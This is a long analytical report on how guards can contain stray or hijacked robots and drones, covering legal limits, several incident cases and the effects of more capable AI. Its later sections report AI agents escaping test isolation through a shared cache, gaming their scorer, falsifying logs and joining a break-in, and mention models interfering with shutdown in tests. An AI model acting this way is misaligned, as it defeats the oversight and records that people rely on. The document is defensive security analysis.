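The argument for disabling a robot before calling its operator is that waiting can make the damage worse, and the guard can't tell in advance how long the wait will be. Nicholson made this point about fires, which can double in size in a minute. The call may also achieve nothing, for example if a hijacker has locked the operator out.

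However, a guard may misjudge a robot, and a disabled robot can be more of a nuisance than a moving one. In the Phoenix case, the officer spoke to Waymo by telephone while the car moved clear of the junction. If he had cut its power, the car would have stayed in the junction until somebody towed it. A disabled robot can also block a fire exit. Routine disabling would help burglars, who could lure a patrol robot off its route so that the guards switch it off.

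A simple comparison of costs settles many cases. Let p be the chance that the robot really is outside its authorisation, L the extra loss from waiting for an answer, and C the cost of stopping a robot that had permission. Disabling first is better when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose waiting risks a loss of $50,000. If a needless stop costs $500 in lost patrol time, the guard should stop the robot whenever the chance that it is outside its authorised tasks exceeds 1%. If the robot is a humanoid that may fall and need $20,000 of repairs, the threshold rises to 29%. These amounts are invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk of injury, which alone would often decide whether to stop the robot.

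An alarm alone may not reach even the 1% threshold. At the earlier example site, which filters alarms against a task list, about one alarm in 155 was real, or 0.6%. The chance that an alarm is real is far higher once an officer has seen on camera that the robot is in the wrong corridor. The better rule is therefore to look first, then stop the robot in whatever way is easiest to reverse, and ask questions afterwards. Locking a door or pressing a wheeled robot's stop button does little harm if the guard is mistaken.

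### Seizing or damaging somebody else's robot

Site management can give guards written authority to stop, restrain and open a robot that the site owns. A leased robot belongs to another company, so the contract should give guards the same authority and state who pays if they break the robot.

A private guard usually has no more power over a stranger's robot than anyone else who acts for the site's owner. The robot remains its owner's property even while it trespasses, but the law in many countries allows people to interfere with property to prevent greater harm. American common law generally lets people interfere with a robot to protect their own property if doing so is reasonably necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the threat, although states differ. In England, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 gives a defence to someone who honestly believes that property needs immediate protection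 and that the means used are reasonable.

Section 228 of the German Civil Code suits robots particularly well because it deals with danger from an object. A person may damage or destroy the object to avert the danger if this is necessary and the damage is not disproportionate. Someone who is to blame for the danger must pay compensation, and this could apply to a site whose guards had cornered or provoked the robot.

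Under any of these rules, a guard could easily justify carrying a 38 kg delivery robot out of a doorway, but would struggle to justify smashing it with an axe once it was behind a locked door, because the door would already have removed most of the danger. The site may need to hold a robot for a while to make it safe, but should then return it or hand it to the police, since refusing to give it back can be unlawful. Copying data from the robot's memory without the owner's permission may break computer misuse laws, so a site that wants the evidence should ask the owner or leave the copying to the police.

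### Radio jamming and drones

Private guards in the United States may not use a jammer to stop a robot that someone is steering by radio, because section 333 of the Communications Act forbids wilful interference with licensed or authorised radio communications. This protection extends to Wi-Fi. In 2014 the hotel company Marriott paid $600,000 to settle Federal Communications Commission allegations that it had blocked guests' own hotspots. A jammer could also silence the guards' own radios and nearby emergency calls, and it would not stop a robot that follows a recorded route. A site may disconnect a robot from the site's own Wi-Fi, and it may put a captured robot in a metal box, which blocks radio signals without transmitting any.

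Jamming a robot may be unlawful even for its owner. In July 2026, FCC staff allowed organisations outside the federal government to jam their own equipment in tests, but only to develop counter-drone technology for public agencies, with an experimental licence and without harming other users. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objects even to that. It cites an appeal court decision that the ban on jamming also covers interference with one's own signals, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

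Drones have their own rules because American law treats them as aircraft, and damaging an aircraft can be a federal crime. Until recently, only federal bodies such as the Department of Defense and the FBI had authority to bring one down (DroneXL, 2025). The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law on 18 December 2025, extended that authority to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. The law lets them act against a drone that poses a "credible threat" to people, critical infrastructure, prisons or large public events (quoted in SecurityInfoWatch).

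The rule implementing the Act has been binding since 1 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). It creates two levels of certification. The first covers detecting and tracking drones, warning their pilots and confiscating drones. The second, which officers must obtain through the FBI's training centre, covers taking control of, disabling or destroying drones. Officers may use only approved types of equipment.

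Police authority to jam drones is less certain than the Act suggests. The FCC's temporary permission to use the radio spectrum lasts 180 days from early July and expires around the end of December 2026 unless the FCC extends it. CTIA also argues that Congress never exempted local police from Section 333, and in August it asked the FCC to reconsider. The Act covers only aircraft, so it gives the police no new power to jam a robot on the ground.

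The SAFER SKIES Act gives private site owners no direct power against drones, though Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority* describes a reporting requirement in the Act as a possible step towards that power for companies like utilities. Until that changes, guards should report the drone, move people under cover, look for the pilot and keep people away from a drone that has landed until the police arrive.

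In the European Union, common rules govern drone flights, but the power to bring a drone down comes from each country's own law and generally belongs to the police or the armed forces. Some governments have been widening that power. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 to let the federal police shoot drones down. In the United Kingdom, a 2021 Act lets police officers order a pilot to land a drone. Private use of jammers is generally illegal in these countries too, so a company with sites in several of them can have all its guards follow the same rule, which is to call the police and not interfere with the drone's radio link.

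## Incident reports: what happened when a robot had to be stopped

Written procedures rely on a guard recognising the robot, reaching its operator and finding the stop control. Real incidents test whether this works, but hardly any of the public ones involve guards. No public report seems to describe guards containing a stray ground robot at a nuclear plant, an airport, a military base or a data centre, though some incidents may have gone unreported because such sites have good reasons to keep them quiet. The documented incidents with ground robots happened on streets, in a restaurant, on a campus and in a factory, and police officers or ordinary staff dealt with most of them. By contrast, officials have confirmed many drones over restricted sites.

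### A delivery robot at a police perimeter

On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, closed off an area while investigating a possible weapons offence. A Dot, DoorDash's delivery robot, was taking food to a customer nearby and drove towards the perimeter. Officers told it to turn round, but it did not respond and kept going, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*, which relays a local television report. During the operation, police also set off a stun grenade at the window of a house, according to KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026). Geo News (2026) reports that nobody from DoorDash was there to control the robot, so the police contacted the company. DoorDash sent a technician, who took the robot away in a truck.

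DoorDash does not accept that anything went wrong. Moritz, a legal writer, quotes its statement that the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting while the police managed the scene. Both accounts can be true if the robot first drove on and then stopped, but it is unclear where it stopped. Geo News says it drove through the scene, while the television account says it moved towards the restricted area and then stayed nearby. Prada (2026), in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*, writes that it did not directly interfere with the operation. The robot's position log would show where it stopped, but none of these reports includes it.

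If DoorDash is right, the case should worry guards more than a malfunction would, because every Dot would presumably do the same. Stopping makes sense in traffic, where a stationary robot is unlikely to hurt anyone, but inside a closed area the robot is still in the way, as San Francisco's fire crews found with driverless cars. The street was presumably open to the robot on any other day, so its map could have been correct until the police arrived. Guards who close a corridor because of a gas leak would face the same problem if a robot's task list still included that corridor.

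The officers began with a spoken order, as they would have with a person. A delivery robot may be unable to obey one, and its remote supervisor may not be listening. If a stray robot does not react to a guard's shout, the guard therefore cannot tell from this whether it is faulty.

None of the reports gives the time between the first order and the technician's arrival, which is the figure a site planner would most want. The friction estimate given earlier implies that two officers could only just have held the robot back once it was standing still. But they would have had to stand in the open near a house where they suspected weapons, so leaving the robot alone was probably the better choice.

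### A humanoid that went on dancing

The best-known case of people struggling to hold a humanoid happened at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. The video spread in mid-March 2026, but Ngo's *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (2026) dates the incident to a few weeks earlier. The robot was dancing so close to a table that its hands hit the top and sent chopsticks and sauce flying. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes how one employee tried to pull it away and could not, so two more joined in, and the robot kept marching on the spot while they held it. One of the staff repeatedly tried to switch it off through an app, according to SFist's *Viral Video of Dancing Robot Going Nuts In Restaurant Was From Cupertino* (2026). Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that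 it carried on for about another minute. It then froze in the middle of a dance move.

eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) reports that the restaurant told NBC News the robot was neither malfunctioning nor out of control. The restaurant said that the robot had come closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the limited space had affected its movement. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* (2026) repeats an employee's statement to a local newspaper that someone had pressed the button for a "crazy dance" in a tight space.

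These explanations are consistent with each other and do not depend on a fault in the robot. The employee's account is also more credible than a simple denial, because the employee blames a colleague. But no outside engineer seems to have examined the robot, and KTVU calls the cause unclear. If the employee is right, the robot was carrying out a command someone gave by mistake, and it was outside its authorisation mainly because of where it stood.

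The most useful detail for guards is that one person failed to restrain the robot and three only just managed, when the earlier estimate for a small humanoid was two. These people had no training and were probably trying not to damage the robot or spill boiling broth, so a practised pair of guards might do better. The robot's legs kept moving after its body had stopped travelling, so although holding a robot keeps it away from other people, somebody still has to switch it off.

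The app made stopping the robot harder. The user needs an unlocked phone, a working connection to the robot and the right screen, while colleagues hold on to a kicking machine. At least one of the three people could have reached a stop button on the robot's back. The reports include no information on whether this model had one.

### Humanoids with a person nearby

In two other cases, the police found the people responsible for the robot close by. This made the robot easy to contain, but there was still a dispute over who or what had controlled it.

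At about 9 p.m. on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies in Macau was using her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot behind her. She did not touch it and was not injured, but she felt ill and went to hospital, according to the police statement in Lusa's *Macau* (2026). Before going to hospital, she argued with the robot in front of a crowd. Mok's *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* describes a video in which two officers led the robot away, one with a hand on its shoulder.

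Accounts differ on what the officers did with the robot. Lusa reports that they took it away to prevent further incidents. The police told the news agency AFP that they "did not seize" it, as quoted in CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026). Mok mostly resolves the conflict by reporting that the police returned the robot to its operator nearby and reminded him to take more care.

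The robot belonged to an education centre that used it for promotion. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robot escorted away by police after startling elderly woman in Macau*, the centre's head said that it was running on a mixture of programmed instructions and remote supervision. He said the woman had stopped on a narrow pavement, the robot waited behind her, and its lights may have startled her when she turned round. If so, the robot did roughly what a cautious designer would want, and the woman still ended up in hospital. The robot was probably still under its operator's control when it walked along with an officer's hand on its shoulder, so the incident did not test physical restraint. Guards should not expect a robot to be as easy to lead away when its operator has lost contact with it.

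The other case is more serious. Shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a humanoid about 1.2 m tall allegedly touched a 16-year-old girl indecently outside a fast-food restaurant in Cologne, Germany. The police suspect that the robot's owner, also 16, and a 19-year-old companion filmed and livestreamed the incident. According to a police spokesman cited in Watson's *Roboter begrapscht 16-Jährige in Köln*, the girl raised the alarm and officers found the two loading the robot into the boot of a car. Heute's *Roboter wegen sexueller Belästigung "festgenommen"* reports that the officers seized the robot and two mobile phones.

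Four days later, investigators were still trying to establish whether the two had deliberately controlled the robot, whose movements could also have been programmed in advance, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Germany* reports that neither suspect had been formally charged and that a police spokesman called the case "new territory". The article also describes online videos in which a man shouts at the robot and pulls it backwards. He may have been losing control of it or performing for the camera.

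Seizing the operator's phone may prove more important than seizing the robot, because the phone can be the remote control and may hold a record of commands that the robot's own memory has lost. Guards who catch a robot near its operator have no police power to seize a phone, but they can note who was holding one, keep the site's camera footage and call the police before that person leaves. These steps will seldom help when someone is steering the robot from another city.

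### Injuries in a factory and on a campus

The clearest success for an emergency stop was at Tesla's factory near Austin, Texas. An engineer was working on software for robots that handle aluminium car parts. According to two unnamed witnesses, whose account Fortune (2023) relays, he did not realise that only two of the three robots were off. The third kept moving, pinned him against a surface and dug its claws into his back and arm. He got free after another worker pressed the emergency stop, and then fell down a scrap metal chute.

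That robot was doing its normal job in its normal place, and the person was where nobody should have been with the power on. The case still matters for containment, because a person held by a robot often cannot reach the stop button, so someone else has to press it. A guard could also make the engineer's mistake. On a site with several identical patrol robots, a guard could switch off the wrong one and approach the stray robot believing it was off. Painting a large number on each robot and checking that the right one's motors are off would make this less likely.

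Sources disagree on the date and severity of the injury. Fortune and The Independent's *Tesla engineer attacked by robot at company’s Giga Texas factory, report says* place the accident in 2021, and The Independent cites an injury report filed with regulators that year. Infobae gives 2023, which is when the press first reported the accident, so 2021 is almost certainly right. Witnesses described a trail of blood. The official report recorded an open wound on the left hand, and Tesla stated that the engineer needed no days off work, according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The severity may lie anywhere between these accounts, because employers have an interest in low injury figures and witnesses tend to remember blood.

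In September 2023, a Starship delivery robot suddenly changed direction and hit an Arizona State University employee, who fell and was hurt. As it began to drive away, it reversed and headed towards her again while she was still on the ground, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered Promo Codes to Apologize*. The campus police report, which records no crime, is a rarer kind of evidence because an officer wrote it from fixed-camera footage the same morning. The footage runs from 08:13:56 to 08:17:10, and an officer had described it in writing by 09:34 (ASU Police, 2023).

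This took little more than an hour and did not require the company's cooperation. The footage shows that the robot reversed, but the company's data would be needed to look for the reason. It could have been avoiding something else or trying to resume its route. A guard should not assume that a robot that has started to leave will keep going. The first job is to move the injured person out of its path, or to put a table or a bin between the person and the robot.

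### Drones over restricted sites

In the public record, drones enter restricted sites far more often than ground robots do. General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, told senators in February 2025 that there had been about 350 drone detections over more than 100 American military installations in the previous year. There is no comparable figure for ground robots. A detection means only that a person or a sensor registered a drone. In the best-known cases, the authorities identified few drones and caught hardly any.

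The US Air Force confirmed that drones appeared over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on the evening of 6 December 2023 and returned repeatedly that month, and the press reported them on 17 nights. Their number and size varied, and the Air Force said that none seemed hostile. It brought none down, and nobody has publicly identified who flew them. Langley is home to some of the world's most advanced fighter aircraft and did not lack guards or weapons, but the military had to weigh what a falling drone or a stray bullet might do to nearby towns, and American law limited what it could do to a drone that posed no immediate threat.

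A month later, a drone got stuck in a tree a few miles from Langley, near a Newport News shipyard that builds warships. Its pilot left without it, and federal agents recovered it and found pictures of naval vessels. He pleaded guilty and received six months in prison. No public evidence connects him with the flights over Langley. In his case, investigators had a machine to examine and pictures that proved what he had done, which they lacked at Langley.

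The drone sightings in New Jersey in late 2024 show how few reports may produce leads. In a joint statement on 16 December, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Department of Defense said that the FBI had received more than 5,000 tips in a few weeks, which produced about 100 leads. The agencies concluded that people had seen a mixture of lawful drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and stars, but acknowledged a limited number of visual sightings of drones over military sites, some in restricted airspace. The White House said in January 2025 that the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes. No agency reported bringing down a drone.

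Shooting at a drone does not guarantee stopping it either. On 21 November 2025, air force personnel at Volkel, a Dutch air base, fired at drones from the ground. The Dutch defence ministry said the drones had left and nobody had found them. Without wreckage, outsiders cannot tell whether any shots hit or be sure what the personnel were aiming at. Two months earlier, drone sightings had halted flights at Copenhagen Airport for about four hours, and the police decided not to shoot because of the passengers, aircraft and fuel below.

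These cases suggest that a private guard force should not count on containing a drone. The armed forces had far more equipment and still failed to do so at Langley over more than two weeks. A site can still limit what a drone can see or reach by covering sensitive equipment and closing roof openings. Guards can also record the time, height and direction of each sighting so that investigators can compare it with aircraft tracks, which would have explained many of the New Jersey reports.

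### The cases side by side

| Case | Who noticed | How it ended | How long it took | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler: delivery robot, 2026 | police officers | a company technician removed it | not published | where it stopped |
| Cupertino: dancing humanoid, 2026 | restaurant staff | three people held it until it was off | at least a minute | fault or wrong button |
| Macau: promotional humanoid, 2026 | a passer-by | police led it away and returned it to its operator | not published | how far a person was steering it |
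| Cologne: privately owned humanoid, 2026 | the girl it allegedly touched | police seized it and two phones | not published | who or what controlled it |
| Tesla: factory robot, probably 2021 | a colleague, from the witnesses' account | the colleague pressed the emergency stop | not published | how badly it hurt the engineer |
| Arizona State University: delivery robot, 2023 | the woman it hit | no stop reported | 3 minutes 14 seconds of footage | why it reversed |
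| Langley: drones, 2023 | the air base | the drones left | 17 nights | who flew them |
| New Jersey: reported drones, 2024 | mostly the public | sightings died down | several weeks | how many had no permission |
| Volkel: drones, 2025 | the air base | personnel fired and the drones left | not established | whether any shot hit |

In all six ground cases, someone close to the robot noticed the problem. None of the reports mentions a geofence alarm or a remote supervisor flagging it, even though the robot in Macau was reportedly under remote supervision at the time. This partly reflects how the cases became public, since people are unlikely to film a robot that a supervisor quietly stops at a boundary. But the cases do show that software limits and supervision can fail to prevent an incident, leaving whoever is nearby to deal with it.

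An emergency stop worked as intended only in the Tesla case, where the button was for a factory robot that its operators knew. None of the ground cases involved a trained guard with a stop control for that particular robot, so none tests the arrangement a well-prepared site would have.

Almost none of the incident reports give response times. To use the timing models, a planner needs to know at least when somebody noticed the robot and when it stopped. The Cupertino incident comes closest to having both times on record, and only because a customer was filming.

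### Why the cases cannot give a rate

News reports cover unusual incidents more often than routine ones. Suppose that people stop 1,000 robots in a year and that ten of those stops involve a struggle. If the press reports half of the struggles but only one in 1,000 of the quiet stops, it will report about five struggles and one quiet stop. More than 80% of the published cases will then involve a struggle, although the true share is 1%. These figures are invented, but nobody has published the real ones, because companies have no general duty to report when a guard stops a robot without a struggle.

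The number of robots in use is not enough to work out how often such incidents happen. Lusa cites an estimate of about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Dividing three well-known humanoid incidents by that number would give only the rate of publicised incidents, since nobody knows how many similar ones went unfilmed. The 15,000 also include robots that never leave a laboratory.

Drone reports have the opposite problem because people often mistake aeroplanes for drones, whereas they rarely mistake other objects for humanoids. A raw count of sightings therefore exaggerates the number of drones, while a count of captures misses nearly all of them. Guillot's figure for detections is between the two and probably more useful than either, although better sensors would raise it even if the number of drones stayed the same.

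Incident databases have the same problems and some of their own. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and labels its summaries as AI-generated. The heading and summary of its entry *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) are about a conference in Beijing, but the explanation describes a shop robot's "aggressive reaction" to a push. This seems to be the incident in Saratov, Russia, where two shop employees had to hold a robot. Anyone counting entries by heading would record the wrong country and the wrong kind of event.

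Another entry, OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), treats the Cupertino incident and one in Houston as a single event. It gives improper operation and malfunction as possible causes, but describes the humanoid's behaviour as uncontrolled, which the restaurant denies. OECD's *Tesla Factory Robot Attacks Engineer, Causing Serious Injury* (2023) refers to serious injuries and a malfunction. Tesla reported no days off work, which casts doubt on how serious the injuries were, and the robot may not have malfunctioned, since somebody had left it switched on.

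Ordinary news reports also change details as they copy one another. KYMA's article of 24 June places the Chandler incident in the same week, nine days after the date other reports give. Infobae describes the Cupertino robot as taking part in an event organised by Disney, perhaps because it wore a bib advertising the Disney film *Zootopia 2*. Such errors matter little for one case but more to a researcher who sorts hundreds of cases by date, setting or cause, and who may count one incident twice because two reports disagree on the year.

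The record is weakest on causes. In the Chandler, Cupertino and Macau cases, the main explanation comes from the company or organisation that used the robot, which had a reason to play down any fault, while people who post videos have a reason to exaggerate it. Neither side has published the command logs that could show what caused the incidents.

These cases show that a delivery robot can reach a police perimeter and stay there, and that a small humanoid can take three untrained people to hold, but not how likely either is. A site could get much better figures if its guards recorded every stop, including routine ones, with the time they noticed the robot, the time it stopped, the method they used and the cause later found in the logs.

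### Whether a robot has resisted capture

None of these cases is verified as a robot resisting capture on its own, and there seems to be no public record of such a case outside tests. The Cupertino robot looked most like one because it kept moving while three people held it, but a dance program that nobody had yet stopped fully explains the movement. The customer who filmed the robot said later that it did not seem to have hit the table on purpose. The Saratov robot's advance on a customer could have come from a programmed routine, an unseen person's command or a faulty balance correction. Infobae attributes most of the documented incidents to software or calibration faults, but it cites no official finding for Saratov. The police robot in Massachusetts that got up again after a gunman knocked it over was working for its operators.

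To prove that a robot filmed pulling away was resisting being stopped, investigators would also need the command log, to rule out a person at the controls, and a copy of the software, to check whether balance control or an unfinished task would produce the same movement. They would then have to show that the robot's planning software had detected the attempt to stop it and had selected the movement in order to avoid being stopped. A robot that walks round a guard because its navigation software treats him as an obstacle would not meet this standard, although it would be just as hard to catch.

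The lack of a verified case of a robot fighting off its guards is only partly reassuring. Video of such a fight would spread widely, so if this happened often in streets and restaurants, a clear case should have surfaced by now. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence for closed sites, where nobody posts the footage. Few of the robots in these reports seem to have had planning software capable of choosing to resist, so their record is weak evidence of how robots with such software would behave.

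## What more capable machines would change

People can usually stop a single robot of the kind on sale today by pushing it over or unplugging it, and this is a common reply to worries about robots. But it works only if someone notices the robot in time, recognises that something is wrong, can reach the robot and has the means to stop it, and if stopping its body ends the harm.

The chance that all five hold is found by multiplying together each one's chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. If each of those chances is 90% (an invented figure), people contain the robot only 59% of the time.

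A more capable machine might be faster, plan better, talk more persuasively, act together with others or take over the building's own systems. Each of these could undermine different assumptions behind using guards and physical containment.

| Premise | What could weaken it | What the defenders would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices in time | a plan that looks like a normal patrol; control of the cameras | a body that anyone in the room can see |
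| They recognise that something is wrong | a plausible explanation; false logs | a task list that the site keeps itself |
| They reach the robot | speed; numbers; control of doors and lifts | mechanical locks and metal keys |
| They have the means to stop it | stronger bodies; several robots at once | a hardware power cut; the robot's limited battery |
| Stopping the body ends the harm | planning software that runs somewhere else | one robot fewer to deal with |

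### Noticing and recognising

The best-documented case of AI systems acting together outside their authorisation happened entirely in software. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) try to break into target software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

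The isolation failed because the agents shared one component, an internal store from which they all installed software. Agents could send messages by creating folders in the store's cache, because other agents could read the folder names. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ruined their own chances of completing their task to get information for the rest.

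The first message on the main board dates from 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, and the first evidence of a link came on 20 July. The agents had therefore been exchanging messages for 11 days before the alert. METR found that when agents discussed tampering with their records, they aimed to fool the scorer, not people, so the delay did not require any attempt to hide from staff.

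The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. A guard who sees a patrol robot in the wrong corridor and does nothing makes the same mistake.

In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the agents also falsified the record, so that it showed one command when they had run another. These were small trials, and METR could see the agents setting them up, but it could not rule out subtler cases. If planning software on a robot could do this, the robot's task log would be unreliable even without an outside attacker.

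All this is weak evidence about robots. A software agent can join an attack in seconds and takes up no room, while 700 Spots would cost more than $120 million at the lowest price given earlier and would be easy to notice. An attacker can avoid that cost by hijacking robots, but then has only as many as the site owns. The finding about the shared component is more relevant to robots. If ten patrol robots use the same map server, one compromised robot may be able to pass instructions to the other nine through it.

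METR's account also has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Their count of the messages is probably more reliable than their sorting of them by topic.

### A robot that argues at the door

A robot connected to a current language model could argue with a guard, unlike the robots in the door experiments, and such models are good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, analysed 18,978 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to persuade someone. The humans included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters prepared for about eight hours and could win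 £1,000.

The debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The AI shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI would have less of an advantage in a conversation at a door than in a written debate. Its written replies averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Speech imposes a similar limit, because a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to say at 150 words a minute, and the guard can interrupt.

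The study did not test spoken or face-to-face persuasion. Its policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a guard's challenge may be over in 30 seconds. The stakes are also much lower in changing an opinion or giving away a few pence than in letting a robot into a server hall, so the results cannot show how often a guard would give in.

A robot that argued only as well as a coached champion debater would still trouble most guards. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and that people were very poor at telling when their partner was making things up. A robot that gives a work order number, a supervisor's name and a reason for the late hour is making such claims. The guard should therefore not have to judge the explanation. A rule can instead require any robot missing from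 the task list to wait until the control room confirms its task. This works equally well however convincing the explanation is.

That rule moves the problem to the control room, where an AI can argue in writing. An officer who gets a well-worded email asking to add the server hall to tonight's list is much closer to the situation of the people in the study. The site can require the officer to ring back on a number already on file, and a second person to approve any new area.

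### Reaching the robot

In the earlier timing example, guards had a 2% chance of interrupting a robot that moved at 5 m/s and had a working pass. Planning can also reduce the chance of interruption by lengthening the response time in the interruption formula. Suppose the planner first sends another robot to set off an alarm at the far end of the site, so that the guards need five minutes to reach the server hall instead of two. The door that holds the fast robot for 300 seconds then gives them a 54% chance of interrupting it, down from 85%. Burglars can also create a diversion, but they need an accomplice willing to risk arrest.

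Having more robots makes this worse because a guard can be in only one place at a time. Suppose four robots try four doors at once, and a pair of guards needs two minutes to reach each robot and three to secure it. The guards reach the fourth robot after 17 minutes, so if each door holds for five minutes, they reach only the first robot in time. With a second pair, guards would reach the last robot after seven minutes. One officer can cancel every robot's pass in a few seconds, however many robots there are, so measures like this lose less of their value than guards do as the number of robots grows.

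Control of the building's systems is the most damaging addition because it can affect detection, delay and response together. An intruder who had it could blank the cameras, open the doors ahead of the robot and lock those ahead of the guards. In the timing example, the figure for a Spot with a working pass falls from 0.54 to 0.08 if locked doors double the guards' response time to four minutes, even with every sensor working. Tripling the robot's speed has a slightly worse effect.

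There seems to be no public case of an AI system taking over a building's doors to help a robot. The nearest evidence is the July attack, in which OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator control across several computing clusters in under 13 hours. Door controllers are different equipment, and some may be easier to break into. Guards who carry metal keys for their own route can still get through when the electronic locks fail.

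The defenders also start with an advantage because they already control the doors, lifts and power sockets. An intruder has to take that control from them without setting off an alarm. A site can preserve this advantage by making sure that at least one barrier on the way to each important room is not connected to the network.

### What current humanoid bodies can do

A robot with a better planner but the same body would have the same battery and motors. Unitree lists a running time of about two hours for its G1 humanoid. This limit offers no protection in the first few minutes, since the robot could travel about 14 km in two hours if it could keep up a pace of 2 m/s. The limit helps a great deal once guards have locked the robot in a room without a charger, because a humanoid uses power even to stand still and the guards can wait for the battery to run out.

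Humanoids fall over. The winner of the first half-marathon for humanoid robots, in Beijing in April 2025, took about two hours and 40 minutes, needed three battery changes and fell once, with people running beside it. The field moves fast, so newer robots have probably improved on that result, but a race course is easier than a stairwell where somebody is pulling at the robot. A fall gives guards a few seconds to act, although some humanoids can get up by themselves.

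Joint counts are a poor guide to what a robot's hands can do. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, lists 43 movable joints for the G1 humanoid, but the robot's maker rates the basic model's arm for a load of only about 2 kg, which takes about 20 newtons to hold up. American accessibility rules allow an ordinary interior door to need up to 22 newtons to open, so the robot might struggle to pull one open, though it could still push one open with its body.

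Other humanoids are stronger. Boston Dynamics says that the Atlas it presented in January 2026 can lift 50 kg, and one or two guards could not be sure of restraining a machine that strong. The company says Atlas can also change its own battery, which would let it work for as long as it can get charged ones, so the site has to lock up the spare batteries as well as switch off the chargers.

Most of these figures come from manufacturers and describe work the robots were built for. Nobody seems to have published a trial of humanoids trying unfamiliar doors, latches and cages while people obstruct them. On present evidence, the fourth premise holds fairly well for one small humanoid and two practised guards. It is weaker for a robot like Atlas, where stopping the robot depends entirely on a hardware power cutoff, especially if the AI model controlling it interferes with its shutdown, as some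 models have in tests.

### The claim that only AI can defend against a hijacked humanoid

Mayoral-Vilches argues that security directed by humans "cannot adequately protect against weaponized humanoids" and that the only workable defence is another AI. He uses "weaponized" mainly for robots that attack computers from inside a trusted network. Humans would be too slow, he argues, because a compromised humanoid could send thousands of probes and launch attacks within seconds, while analysts may not read the logs until hours or days later.

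His evidence is a demonstration on one G1. He installed an AI program for finding security flaws, built with a framework called CAI, and used it to examine the robot's connections to Unitree's servers. It found two serious flaws, a private key that any program on the robot could read and a connection that did not check the server's identity. But one server rejected a login without credentials, another connection failed, and the test compromised nothing outside the robot.

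The demonstration supports the claim that a humanoid can carry an automated attacker into a building's network. It does not test the claim about defence, because it included no human defenders, did not measure how long they would need, and did not show a defensive AI outperforming them. It also did not test physical force. A program that can probe a network a thousand times a second can still reach the server hall only as fast as the robot walks.

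Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, a robot security company that develops CAI, so he and the company stand to gain if customers decide they need automated defence. This doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to look for independent tests. His own advice also weakens the case for automated defence. He writes that completely isolating a robot from the network can guarantee that it sends no data out, though this makes the robot much less useful. People can choose to do this months in advance, and it works however fast the attacker is.

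The July break-in offers evidence for both sides. The agents gained control of systems much faster than OpenAI's staff connected them to the attack, which supports his worry about speed. But people directed the response that stopped them. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 message stores and removed 22 administrator accounts.

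A fair test would give a red team a hijacked humanoid robot and a goal, such as copying a file or reaching a certain room. Human defenders would have ordinary tools such as a network cut-off, door locks and a stop transmitter. If they repeatedly stopped the robot before it reached its goal, the strong form of the claim would be false. If they failed without automated monitoring but succeeded with it, the claim would gain support. A mixed result seems most likely, in which the defenders need software to detect the attack in time but can lock the doors themselves.

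### When the planning software runs elsewhere

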